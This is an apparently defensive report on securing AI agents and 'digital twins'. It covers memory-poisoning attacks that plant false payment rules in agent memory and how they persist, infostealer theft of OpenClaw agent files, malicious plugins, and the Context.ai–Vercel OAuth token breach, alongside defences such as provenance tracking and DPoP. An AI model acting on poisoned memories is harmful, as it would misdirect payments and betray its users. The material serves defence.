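The finance director could also approve memories herself. She would recognise a false statement about her own preferences, but she could not tell that a new account number for Norvik was false without telephoning the supplier. If she had to approve dozens of trivial memories a day, she would probably start approving them without reading them. It would be better to require her approval only for changes to bank accounts, payment limits and the people who receive confidential mail.

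### Recording where a memory came from

If the software records that a payment rule came from an outside email, it can refuse to act on the rule however convincing it sounds. That record is hard to keep when the agent rewrites what it has read. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that summarises a web page in its own words. The resulting note looks like the agent's own memory and has no record of its untrusted source.

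In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) address this by attaching a digital signature to each memory and recording which earlier memories influenced it. A summary of an untrusted email then remains untrusted. In their tests, the full system reduced the success rate of three kinds of attack to zero and added less than a millisecond to each operation. But they tested the mechanism in isolation, in a setting with no randomness. In everyday use, its protection depends on correctly detecting when one memory has influenced another, which is harder if the agent has thoroughly reworded the earlier one.

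*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* objects that MemLineage never lets legitimate information from an untrusted source lead to an action. Norvik may really have changed banks, so the company would need a way for an authorised person to check the new account and enter it as a trusted fact.

OpenClaw's documentation describes a less complete version of this defence. The software labels each piece of memory by origin, such as the assistant's owner or an untrusted source, and leaves out untrusted material when it consolidates its notes. Tools with the necessary access can still write to the memory files directly. In a test by the security vendor IronCore Labs, OpenClaw recognised many malicious emails but still copied parts of them into its daily notes.

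A softer approach is to rank trusted memories higher without excluding the others. *Utility Under Attack* found no usable setting for this. For example, the false message about payment limits has a similarity of 0.99 to the clerk's question, while the genuine memo has 0.93. Adding 0.05 to the score of every trusted text would leave the false message on top. Adding 0.2 would put the memo first, but it would also put a trusted text with a similarity of only 0.80 above a supplier's honest, relevant message at 0.97.

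### Expiry and rollback

Deleting old memories limits how long a false one can do harm, but it also removes useful information. *MemPoison* tested a memory that gradually forgets entries. After 40 more rounds of harmless conversation, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. The agent's accuracy on ordinary questions had fallen from 94% after ten rounds to 86% after 40. An attacker can make a false memory look important so that the software keeps it.

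False memories faded in four of the five systems that Yang and colleagues tested over long series of mixed tasks. In the fifth, Letta, which keeps a core set of memories in every prompt, the attack continued to affect about 15% of tasks. Deleting memories after a fixed period would not suit a finance director's twin well, because Norvik's payment terms may be years old and still correct.

When the company discovers a false memory, deleting it may not be enough. An agent that acts on a false rule may record what it did in a new note that repeats the rule. With Yang and colleagues' strongest attacks, 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved false information retrieved at least one of these later copies, depending on the system. Hermes can also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure and refine it each time, so a malicious step can survive after someone deletes the original memory.

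A record of which memories influenced others would help the company find copies of the false memory. Without one, the company can restore a backup from before the attack, which is quicker than retraining an adapter on clean data. But it first has to work out when the attack began, and if the false memory went unused for three weeks, restoring the backup also erases three weeks of genuine notes.

Restoring a memory does not recover money already paid out. The company can reduce the risk of such losses by keeping suppliers' bank details and signature limits in its accounting system, where the twin can read but not change them, and by having the payment software enforce them. A false memory could still make the twin give a clerk the wrong answer, but the software would refuse a €60,000 payment without the chief executive's signature.

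## Malware that took an OpenClaw agent's files, February 2026

In mid-February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had stolen an OpenClaw agent's files from its user's computer. The files included the agent's instructions, its notes about the user and two credentials that control access to the agent. The malware was an infostealer, a program that searches a computer for passwords and other valuable data and sends them to a criminal.

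The Hacker News reported that OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, had gained more than 200,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub since its release in November 2025. It is designed to act for its user, not to imitate them, but it is built like a tool-using twin and usually keeps its files on the user's computer.

### A user described in text files

According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, most of an agent's information is stored in a folder of plain text files. The agent is not trained on its user. In the folder, AGENTS.md contains the agent's operating instructions, and SOUL.md describes its persona, tone and limits. USER.md records the user's preferences, communication style and relationships. MEMORY.md keeps lasting facts and decisions, and the agent also writes a daily log. Settings, logins and transcripts are stored in other folders.

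SOUL.md describes the agent's own persona. If the finance director used OpenClaw, SOUL.md might contain instructions to be cheerful and to ask before sending anything, while USER.md would list facts such as her preference for short emails and that Norvik is a supplier. She could turn the agent into a simple twin by rewriting SOUL.md as "Answer as the finance director" and adding a few of her emails.

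By default, OpenClaw puts up to about 60,000 characters of these files into the prompt, which is about 60 KB of English text. That is less than a hundredth the size of the 8 MB adapter described earlier, and a thief can read it in any text editor.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the finance director types "Ask Norvik to resend the June invoice" into OpenClaw's program on her laptop. The program passes the message to the gateway, the part of OpenClaw that runs all the time and connects the user, the model and the tools. The table simplifies the process that OpenClaw's *Agent loop* and *Gateway protocol auth* describe.

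| Step | File or credential used |
|---|---|
| The program connects to the gateway and proves that it may give orders | The gateway token in openclaw.json, and a signature made with the private key in device.json |
| The gateway builds the prompt | AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, USER.md, MEMORY.md and the conversation so far |
| The gateway sends the prompt to the model | A login for the company that runs the model |
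| The model writes a request to send an email | None |
| OpenClaw sends the email | A token for her mailbox |
| OpenClaw saves the conversation | A transcript on the laptop |

If she wrote from WhatsApp instead, OpenClaw would receive the message through a stored WhatsApp login and check that she was an approved sender. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels send strangers a pairing code and don't process their messages.

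According to OpenClaw's May 2026 security guide, by default the agent could run commands on its computer without asking for approval. A thief who could give the agent orders could therefore do much more than send email, and might control the whole laptop.

### What Hudson Rock found

Hudson Rock's evidence comes from files on one infected computer, which it showed in screenshots. Alon Gal, the company's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer known since 2018. The malware took openclaw.json, which contained the victim's email address, workspace location and gateway token. It also took device.json with its private key, soul.md, and what Hudson Rock called memory files, including AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md.

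The malware used a general routine that collected files by extension and folder name, and it had no module written for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock concluded that it had found the agent's files inadvertently, but also gave ".openclaw" as an example of the folder names the routine looked for. If that name was on the malware's list, someone had put it there, and the theft was less accidental than Hudson Rock suggests.

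Hudson Rock reported no misuse of the files, and its statements about the consequences are inferences, some of them weak. For example, it thought the memory files probably contained private messages and calendar events, partly because soul.md told the agent to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. That instruction is little evidence of what the agent wrote down.

Enki, Hudson Rock's AI system, generated the assessment that a thief could use the files for a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity. The report also concluded that the thief had gained a session token for the victim's AI models, but the only token it described in detail was the gateway's, which gives access to a model only through the victim's own installation.

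### What a thief could do with each file

| Stolen file | Possible use | Condition | What the victim can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| openclaw.json | Give the agent orders | The thief can reach the gateway, which may also have to accept the thief's device | Replace the gateway token |
| device.json | Sign in as the victim's device | The thief can reach the gateway, and the device is still approved | Remove the approval and create a new key |
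| soul.md and AGENTS.md | Learn how the agent behaves and what it may do | None | Change the instructions, though the thief keeps the old ones |
| MEMORY.md | Read facts about the user and write more convincing fraudulent messages | None | Nothing that recovers the information |

The gateway listens on port 18789, a numbered address within the computer. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, a gateway on an ordinary computer accepts connections only from that computer by default. A thief elsewhere could therefore use the token only if the owner had opened the port to the network or installed OpenClaw in a container, a packaged environment where the default is more open.

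The security company SecurityScorecard found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, according to The Hacker News. Hudson Rock did not establish that the victim's installation was one of them. Malware still running on the victim's computer would not have needed an open port, because it could have connected to the agent from that computer.

Even with an open port, the token alone might not have given the thief access, because the gateway normally requires the owner to approve a new device that connects from elsewhere. This rule probably applied at the time of the theft, since it appears in a copy of the early-2026 manual published by OpenClawBot. But the private key in device.json could let the thief sign in as a device the owner had already approved, which makes the two files much more dangerous together than either would be alone.

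### Shutting the thief out

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* advises a victim to stop the gateway, close it to the network, and then replace the gateway token and the logins for connected services. It also recommends reading the logs and transcripts to see what the agent did. Its list of credentials to replace does not mention the device key, but OpenSkyNet's *devices*, a copy of part of OpenClaw's manual, gives a command that removes an approved device.

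Stopping the gateway first was particularly important in February. OSV's *CVE-2026-41356* (2026) records that, in versions before 2026.3.31, replacing a device's token did not end connections that were already open. A thief who had connected before the replacement could have kept giving orders until something else closed the connection. The entry rates the flaw's severity as low, and an attacker needed stolen credentials to exploit it.

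The victim must also remove the malware before creating new credentials, or it can steal those too. Malware can edit files as well as copy them, so the victim should compare the agent's instructions and notes with a clean backup. Hudson Rock did not report any changes, but a new line in AGENTS.md would affect every later session, much like a planted memory.

The case only partly fits Gelfand and colleagues' claim that stolen tokens are the main risk of a tool-using twin. The gateway token and device key could have let a thief hijack the agent, but only under certain conditions, and the victim could cancel both the token and the key. The thief needed nothing more to read the stolen notes, and the victim could not undo that exposure.

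### What later thieves wanted

Hudson Rock predicted that malware authors would soon write modules for agents' files, as they already had for Chrome and Telegram. Later attacks have moved in that direction, but the thieves mostly wanted things they could use or sell quickly.

Criminals were already using OpenClaw's popularity to spread ordinary malware. ClawHub, the public collection of OpenClaw add-ons called skills, had hosted more than 300 malicious skills by February, according to SC Media's *Infostealer exfiltrates sensitive OpenClaw files*. OpenClaw then arranged for the scanning service VirusTotal to check the collection, but attackers began hosting the malware on lookalike websites and using skills to lure users there. In June, Fadilpašić's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that delivered infostealers for Macs.

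**Claude sessions, August 2026.** Anthropic warned users that criminals had stolen login sessions for its Claude models. A login session keeps a user signed in, so anyone who copies it can get in without the password or the second code that many accounts require. According to Anthropic's notice, which Malwarebytes reproduced, the criminals stole the sessions with "common infostealer malware" and used them to consume the victims' paid usage. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) adds that victims whose accounts bought more usage automatically could also face extra charges.

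Anthropic signed the affected users out and removed their saved payment cards. According to Paganini (2026), in *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions*, Anthropic believed the malware had been on people's computers, possibly for some time, and had no reason to think it came through Claude. The security company Gridinsoft warned that signing a user out ends the copied session but leaves the malware in place, so it can steal the next session when the victim logs in again.

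The theft that Anthropic described was of computing time, although a Claude account can contain years of private conversations. A thief who wants free use of a model does not need to know anything about the account's owner.

The next attack came through a memory plugin for OpenClaw. The plugin is part of MemOS, MemTensor's open-source software that gives AI agents a memory. On 23 September 2026, attackers published infected versions of the plugin and of a related Python package, according to *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026). Users who installed these versions also got an infostealer called sckit.

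The infected plugin started sckit whenever OpenClaw's gateway started and whenever the agent looked up a memory. At each lookup, it also passed sckit the text of the user's current prompt, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*. If the finance director asked about redundancies, the malware would have received her question, along with any password or key she had pasted into the prompt.

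But sckit mainly looked for developers' credentials. 林 lists tokens for publishing software, keys for cloud services and payment systems, and logins for the chat service Slack, among others. With a publishing token, the attackers could infect more packages, and sckit contained code to do this, though nobody had seen it spread that way when the report appeared. The attackers had written code specifically for OpenClaw, but they used it to gain access. The list of targets did not include the agent's persona or its accumulated notes.

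**Tensorlake, October 2026.** A worm, malware that copies itself from one victim to others, appeared on 8 October in a software package from the AI company Tensorlake. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identified the infected version. Cross's *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (2026) reports that the worm searched for Claude configuration files as well as cloud credentials. This incident comes closest to Hudson Rock's prediction, because the worm was designed to look for an AI tool's files.

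The worm also installed a program that monitored the stolen GitHub tokens and deleted the user's home folder if the tokens stopped working. To avoid this, victims had to remove the program before cancelling the tokens, but people usually cancel stolen credentials first and clean up afterwards.

These attacks suggest that thieves have been more interested in an agent's credentials than in its notes about a person. The notes would be worth more to a fraudster who had already chosen a victim, such as the pump company's finance director, than to someone who collects data from thousands of computers. The attacks don't establish how common agent-specific malware is, since thieves have no reason to advertise it.

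### Protecting an agent's files on a computer

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends that users restrict the files to one user account and encrypt the disk. Restricting the files keeps out other people who use the same computer. But neither measure stops an infostealer the user opens by mistake, because the malware can normally read everything the user can.

Running the agent under a separate account on the computer, or on a separate machine, protects better against thefts like the one Hudson Rock reported. If the finance director opens an infected attachment in her everyday account, the malware cannot read the agent's folder unless it also gains administrator rights. But the agent then loses easy access to her files and browser, so she has to share whatever it needs.

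Giving the agent a separate account helps less when the malware arrives through the agent. The infected MemTensor plugin would have run inside that account, with access to the agent's notes and tokens, but would have had more trouble reaching the finance director's other files. She could limit the damage further by giving the agent its own mailbox, but that would defeat the purpose of a twin that sends mail in her name.

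Another defence is the operating system's key storage, such as the keychain on a Mac, which encrypts credentials and can release them only to approved programs. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that OpenClaw stored tokens and keys unencrypted in text files and recommended key storage instead. OpenClaw has since moved its model logins from text files to a database, but a thief can copy a database file as easily as a text file.

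According to OpenClaw, users can now also replace the gateway token in openclaw.json with a reference to a secret stored elsewhere. Malware that took the file would then get the reference instead of the token. This would probably have protected the token in February, unless the malware also took a file containing the secret.

More thorough malware can also get into key storage. Plushcap summarises a Socket report on ten malicious packages that stole credentials from the key storage of Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Key storage is still worthwhile because it protects credentials from malware that only copies files, and the user has to do little more than answer an occasional permission request.

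NVIDIA's NemoClaw prevents a different attack, in which someone tricks the agent into revealing a key. The agent sends its requests to the model without the key, and a gateway adds it on the way. But NVIDIA says the gateway normally reads the key from a file on the same computer, where an infostealer could find it. An operator can avoid this by supplying the key when the software starts.

Encrypting a login token may not protect it if the service accepts it in encrypted form. The identity company Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI, in a collection of infostealer data released on 2 August 2026. A thief could not read them but might still have been able to log in by sending any unexpired ones to the service unchanged.

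Hardware-bound keys prevent this kind of reuse because the private key stays inside a security chip, which signs messages but never releases the key. If OpenClaw kept its device key in such a chip instead of in device.json, malware could not copy it. The gateway already requires devices to sign a fresh number each time they connect, so a thief with only the gateway token would normally have to wait for the owner to approve a new device. OpenClaw's recommended protections for stored secrets do not include hardware-bound keys.

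A website could bind its login sessions to a chip in the same way, so that a copied Claude session would not work on another computer. Malware still running on the victim's computer could use the chip to produce signatures, but the thief would have to keep working through that computer, where security software might detect the activity.

A hardware-bound key protects access to the agent but not the agent's notes. An agent could encrypt its notes in MEMORY.md and keep the encryption key in the chip or the operating system's key storage. That would have protected the notes from the file sweep in February, but not from malware running inside the agent.

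The finance director can limit what malware could steal by keeping sensitive matters out of the notes and deleting old transcripts. The transcripts matter at least as much as MEMORY.md, because they can contain the full text of emails and documents that the agent opened. If the agent summarised an email about redundancies for her in January, deleting the line about it from MEMORY.md would leave the email itself in the transcript.

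## Stolen Context.ai tokens and the Vercel breach, 2026

The OpenClaw user's credentials were on a personal computer, but many people let an online service hold theirs. In March 2026, an intruder got into the cloud systems of Context.ai, a small AI company, and probably stole tokens that gave access to its users' accounts on other services. The intruder used one token to get into the Google account of an employee at Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other businesses. From there, the intruder reached secrets belonging to Vercel's customers.

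Context.ai's product was a suite of AI agents for office work. It was not a digital twin, because it did not imitate anyone. However, a service that acts in someone's accounts must hold permission to do so, and a company that hosts tool-using twins would have to hold the same kind of permission.

### How a service gets permission to act for someone

Services that needed access to a user's account on another service used to ask for the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The service had to store the password and could do anything the user could. The user could revoke one service's access only by changing the password, which also revoked access for all the others. The OAuth standard replaced this practice by giving each service its own limited credentials.

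Suppose the finance director signs up for an online service that runs her twin and needs her Google mail and calendar.

1. The service sends her browser to Google with a list of the permissions it wants, which OAuth calls scopes. One scope might cover reading her calendar, and another sending mail.
2. She signs in to Google with her password and a code from her phone. Google shows her the list, and she agrees. The service never sees the password or the code.
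3. Google sends her browser back to the service with a temporary code. The service exchanges it, along with credentials of its own, for an access token and usually a refresh token.
4. When the twin needs to read an email, the service sends the access token with its request. Google checks that the token is still valid and covers reading mail.
5. The access token expires, often after about an hour. The service sends Google the refresh token and gets a new access token. The finance director need not do anything, and may be asleep.
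6. The access ends when she or her company's administrator withdraws permission, or when the refresh token expires.

The service has to store each user's refresh token because the twin must work while the user is away. A service with 10,000 users may therefore have 10,000 refresh tokens in one database.

An ordinary access token works for anyone who has it. Google issued the token after checking the password and phone code at step 2, so a thief with a valid token can start at step 4, which requires neither. Changing the password may not help. In January 2025, the IETF, which sets internet standards, published guidance that allows services to cancel refresh tokens after a password change but does not require this.

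Refresh tokens are more useful to a thief than ordinary access tokens because they carry all the permissions the user granted and can produce new access tokens for months. If a service runs on its own servers, the standard requires Google to accept a refresh token only together with the service's own credentials, a protection that ordinary access tokens lack. Someone who finds only the refresh token in a log file therefore cannot use it, but an intruder inside the service's cloud systems may find both the token and the credentials.

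### A consumer tool on a work account

In June 2025, Context.ai launched its AI Office Suite, which used agents to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. According to the company's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), users could also let the agents act in their other applications through a connection that another company provided.

At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel itself was not a customer. Vercel's Google settings apparently let employees do this without anyone else's approval. This gave the agents broad access to a corporate account, and Vercel's security staff may not have heard of Context.ai.

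### From one token to customers' secrets

The two companies' statements agree on the main events from March onward. The evidence for the February infection comes from Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026). Hudson Rock also reported the OpenClaw theft.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer | Hudson Rock |
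| March | An intruder enters Context.ai's cloud systems and probably takes users' tokens | Context.ai |
| Not disclosed | The intruder uses one token to enter a Vercel employee's Google account | Both companies |
| Not disclosed | The intruder reaches the employee's Vercel account, then internal systems and customers' variables | Vercel |
| 19 April | Both companies publish statements | Both companies |

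Hudson Rock found the Context.ai employee's data among records stolen by Lumma Stealer, a common infostealer. The computer's browser history showed searches for cheats for the game Roblox, which criminals often use to spread such malware. The stolen data included logins for Google Workspace, Google's email and office software for companies, and for several services for running software.

Hudson Rock called it "highly probable" that the intruder got in this way, mainly because its database contained no other infection at Context.ai. That doesn't rule out a phishing email or an infection that never reached the database. The timing fits Hudson Rock's explanation, and TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise'* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, later said the attacker seemed to have spread malware in search of valuable tokens.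 But Context.ai's statement does not mention malware, and Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) describes the link as unconfirmed.

Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) nevertheless lists the infection as confirmed, citing Context.ai's statement. An earlier version dated the start of the attack to June 2024, 22 months before disclosure. On 21 April, Trend Micro corrected the date to February 2026, about two months before disclosure.

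Hudson Rock had held the stolen logins for over a month. It argues that cancelling them at once would have prevented the whole attack. That is true only if the intruder used them. Hudson Rock also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells warnings about stolen logins.

It is also unclear which tokens the intruder took from Context.ai. A stolen access token would probably have worked for about an hour, long enough to copy a lot of mail. A refresh token would have lasted far longer, but using it would normally have required Context.ai's own credentials. According to Vercel (2026), the compromise of Context.ai's Google connection potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations. This suggests the intruder had more than one employee's token, though the companies have not named other victims.

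Nobody has explained how the intruder got from the Google account to the employee's Vercel account. A token that can read mail does not by itself log its holder in to the owner's other services. Trend Micro suggests that the intruder may have used single sign-on (which lets one account open others), found passwords in mail or documents, or gone through another connected tool. Mail access alone can be enough to take over accounts on many services, because they let people reset a password through an emailed link. A thief who can read the finance director's mailbox might get into her other accounts this way, including ones her twin was never connected to.

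The companies describe no step at which the intruder had to write like the employee or persuade a colleague of anything. The intruder used a token that Google's software accepted and an account that Vercel's systems accepted, so current twins' limited ability to imitate people would not have protected anyone.

The intruder then read environment variables, which are values that customers store with Vercel for their programs to use while running. They often include database passwords and keys for payment services. Vercel's systems could decrypt an ordinary variable and display it again, so encryption did not protect it from an intruder with the right access. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which stops anyone from reading it back through Vercel's settings once it is saved, but this option was off by default at the time.

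Vercel reported no evidence that the intruder had read sensitive variables, according to VPN Central's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* (2026). Vercel's bulletin describes the affected customers as a "limited subset" and gives no number. The company later searched its logs more widely and found a small number of additional victims. It declared the incident closed on 16 October.

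One customer said that OpenAI sent a warning on 10 April about a leaked key that existed only at Vercel. If so, at least one secret was in circulation nine days before the public announcement. This is a single report, and it does not show that Vercel knew about the breach by then.

The intruder's identity is unknown. Someone calling themselves ShinyHunters, the name of a well-known criminal group, tried to sell the data. A Google analyst thought the seller was probably an imposter, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*. Rauch strongly suspected that the attackers had used AI to work faster. He cited their speed and their knowledge of Vercel, which a well-prepared human team could also have had.

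### What failed and what held

| Point in the chain | What failed | What held |
|---|---|---|
| Context.ai's cloud systems | An intruder got in, and the company did not learn until April that users' tokens were probably stolen | Context.ai stopped the intrusion in March, and its separate product for businesses was unaffected |
| The employee's consent | A consumer tool got broad access to a work account | Nothing that either company has described |
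| The employee's Google account | The token worked without a password or a second factor | Nothing that either company has described |
| Vercel's systems | One employee's account led to customers' secrets | Sensitive variables apparently stayed unreadable |
| Vercel's published software | Nothing | Vercel and outside companies found no tampering |

The last row matters because programmers worldwide build websites with Vercel's software. An intruder who had altered that software could have reached many more people than the customers whose variables leaked.

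CyberScoop observed that each company put some of the blame on the other. Context.ai pointed to the broad permissions the employee had granted and to Vercel's settings, while Vercel traced the incident to Context.ai. Both criticisms are valid, because this route would have been closed if either Context.ai had protected the token or Vercel had prevented the employee from granting those permissions.

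Context.ai also had a chance to limit the damage in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the cloud systems and the product. But closing a service does not cancel the permissions its users have given it. Google holds the record of those permissions, and a thief who already has a usable token can keep using it. The statement includes no mention of cancelling users' tokens in March. A company that finds an intruder near a store of tokens should cancel them all without waiting for proof of theft. Users then have to reconnect their accounts, but this is a minor inconvenience, and in this case the product was closing anyway.

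Cancelling the tokens in March would have blocked this route into Vercel if the intruder had not yet used the Vercel employee's token. Trend Micro dates the use of that token to March, though neither Context.ai nor Vercel does, so even a quick response might have come too late.

The bulletin warned Vercel's customers that deleting a project or their whole account would not disable a stolen key. They had to replace the key at the service that issued it. According to Trend Micro, they then had to publish their applications again, because versions already running keep using the old value.

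### Other thefts from companies that hold tokens

The best-known precedent, in August 2025, was much larger. Attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a website chat tool owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to copy customer records from Salesforce. Google's analysts said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attack didn't require these organisations to make a mistake that month, because they had connected Drift to Salesforce long before.

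Something similar happened at Klue, which sells software for tracking a company's competitors. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an attacker used a stolen GitHub credential to add code to Klue's software on 11 June 2026. The code collected access and refresh tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and told Klue the next day, and Klue replaced the credentials that morning. The quick warning probably prevented a good deal of harm to customers, but an attacker with a working token can copy many records in a day.

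A connector built for AI assistants can also leak credentials. The German web host Mittwald offered one that let customers manage their websites through AI assistants. Somebody exploited a flaw in it to steal users' session tokens and break into 56 customer projects, according to David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*.

The malware that took an OpenClaw agent's files in February had to infect the user's own computer. In the Drift, Klue and Mittwald thefts, the attacker attacked a company and got credentials for many customers at once. The finance director could keep her laptop free of malware and still lose control of her mailbox because an employee of her twin's provider downloaded a game cheat.

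These cases are also better evidence than the OpenClaw theft for the TrendAI researchers' claim that the main risk of tool orchestration is stolen tokens, because the attackers used the tokens they took. But the threat is not specific to twins, since a website chat tool also holds tokens. A twin that ran on the company's own server with its own narrow credentials would be a harder target than the AI Office Suite.

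### Preventing the permission

The most reliable way to stop the attack from reaching Vercel would have been to require an administrator's approval before an employee could connect an outside application. Google Workspace has settings for this. If Vercel had used them to block unknown applications, Context.ai would not have held a token for the employee's work account.

Approval takes time because somebody has to examine each tool. Staff who wait weeks for an answer may copy company documents into a personal account, where the administrator can't see them. Keeping a list of approved tools and deciding quickly on new ones would reduce this problem. Trend Micro also recommends withdrawing access from applications that nobody has used for 90 days, which is easy and harms almost no one.

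An approved supplier can still have its tokens stolen. Drift's and Klue's customers had chosen to connect them, so a review might well have approved both. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) states the general principle that a system is no more secure than everything that has control over it. When the employee clicked "Allow All", the security of Vercel's Google accounts came to depend partly on what Context.ai's staff did on their computers.

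SpecterOps concludes that narrow scopes are necessary but not sufficient, and that companies should map what an attacker could reach from each connected tool. SpecterOps sells software for this mapping, but its conclusion is sound. The damage at Vercel came from the steps the attacker took after getting into the Google account, and no list of scopes would have shown those steps.

Narrower token scopes might have stopped the attack. An agent that builds presentations can do most of its work with access to a few chosen files, and a token limited to those files would not have given the intruder access to the employee's mailbox. This limit might not have helped if one of the files contained a password. Nobody has said how the intruder moved on from the Google account, so no one can be sure that narrower scopes would have been enough.

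A twin benefits less from narrow scopes than an ordinary agent does. A twin that answers the finance director's mail in her name needs permission to read and send mail, which is exactly what a fraudster wants. Her company can still withhold any permissions the twin does not need, such as access to her shared folders or the right to change her forwarding rules.

### Making a stolen token useless

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen access token works. If tokens last 60 minutes and a thief copies the store at a random moment, the average token has 30 minutes left, which is enough time for software to download thousands of emails. An intruder who still has access to the service can also steal the next token.

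Refresh tokens need other protection. The IETF's guidance includes rotation, where each use of a refresh token produces a new one and cancels the old. Suppose a thief copies the finance director's refresh token at 10:00. At 10:30 her twin's provider uses it and gets a replacement. At 11:00 the thief presents the old one. Google has now received the same token twice and cannot tell which party is the thief, so it cancels the replacement as well. The thief loses access, and the director has to approve the service again.

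Rotation would not have worked well at Context.ai, because it exposes a thief only when the legitimate service and the thief both use the token, and Context.ai closed its service in March. After that, a thief with a refresh token and the service's credentials could have kept refreshing it alone. The IETF also advises expiring unused refresh tokens, but the thief's own use would have kept this one active. If nobody noticed the theft, only a fixed end date, after which the employee had to sign in and approve access again, would have stopped the thief.

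A stronger defence ties the token to a key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out a standard for this. The service creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key K. When it asks for an access token t, the company that issues the token attaches H(K), the hash of the public key. With every later request, the service sends t, K and a signature made with the private key:

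s = Sign(method, address, time, ID, H(t))

The method is the type of request, such as fetching or sending data, and the address is where the request goes. The ID is a number the service uses only once. The receiving server accepts the request only if K confirms the signature, H(K) matches the hash attached to the token, and H(t) matches the token it received. Someone who has the token but not the private key cannot produce s. An intercepted signature works only for a short time and only for the same type of request to the same address. A server can prevent this reuse by rejecting any ID it has already seen.

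DPoP protects a stolen token only if the thief does not also have the private key. A hosted service may keep the key on the same server as the tokens, where an intruder could copy both. If the key were bound to hardware, the intruder could not copy it and could use stolen access tokens only while inside the service's systems.

DPoP with a hardware-bound key would probably have stopped the intruder from using stolen access tokens once Context.ai closed its cloud systems in March, but it might not have kept them out of the Vercel employee's account before then. DPoP would have helped little if the key had been stored in an ordinary file.

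Fett and colleagues do not tie the refresh tokens of server-based services to the DPoP key, because the standard already ties them to the service's own credentials. Those credentials therefore need the same protection as the key. If the credentials are just a password in a settings file, a thief can copy the file, create a new key and request new access tokens tied to that key.

The finance director and her twin's provider can use DPoP only if the company that runs the mailbox supports it. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that the social network Bluesky requires DPoP and that a security standard for banking accepts it as one of two options. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, recommends tokens tied to their sender.

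Monitoring is a cheaper additional safeguard. Context.ai's service presumably sent its requests from a limited set of network addresses, so a request using one of its tokens from any other address should have raised an alarm. Trend Micro recommends such alarms. Klue's case shows that a large provider such as Salesforce can notice unusual use within a day. Alarms limit the damage but rarely prevent the first theft, and there will be false alarms when a service moves to new servers.

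### Giving an agent its own identity

With "Allow All", Context.ai's agents acted as the Vercel employee. A company can instead give an agent its own account, with which people share only the files it needs. A stolen token then gives access to the agent's account rather than a person's. At Vercel, this would probably have kept the attacker out of the hosting systems, because an account for making presentations would not have needed access to them.

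Giving the twin a separate account would also make the logs more useful. If the finance director and her twin share one account, the company may struggle to tell which of them read an email. With separate accounts, the company can switch off the twin without locking her out, and it can use one rule to block every agent from approving payments.

Giving the twin a separate identity has the same drawback as giving it a separate mailbox, because its mail no longer comes from the finance director. A compromise is to let the twin act on her behalf and record both identities, so that colleagues can see which of them wrote a message, or at least the mail system logs it. This is honest towards recipients and should be good enough for most work at a pump manufacturer. But if the twin can still read her whole mailbox, anyone who steals its token can read it too.

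Separate agent accounts would not have helped if the employee had ignored them. Someone who signs up for a free tool will use the account they already have, so the company also has to block unapproved tools from connecting to employees' own accounts.

In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on how organisations should identify software and AI agents, limit what they may do and record on whose authority they act. The paper proposed a project to demonstrate existing standards, including OAuth, but set no requirements.

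OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, released a list in 2025 of ten risks from "non-human identities", the accounts and credentials that software uses. The risks include vulnerable third parties, excessive permissions and long-lived secrets. The first two apply to the Vercel breach, and the third does too if the intruder took a refresh token. A separate OWASP list for AI agents, published in December 2025, includes the abuse of identity and privilege.

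Both lists were therefore available before the theft, and Vercel could have prevented it by enforcing their advice on third parties and permissions in its Google settings. The pump company does not have to wait for a finished standard on agent identity. It can block unapproved connections now, give the twin its own account, and make sure somebody knows how to cancel its tokens at weekends, since Vercel and Context.ai announced the breach on a Sunday.
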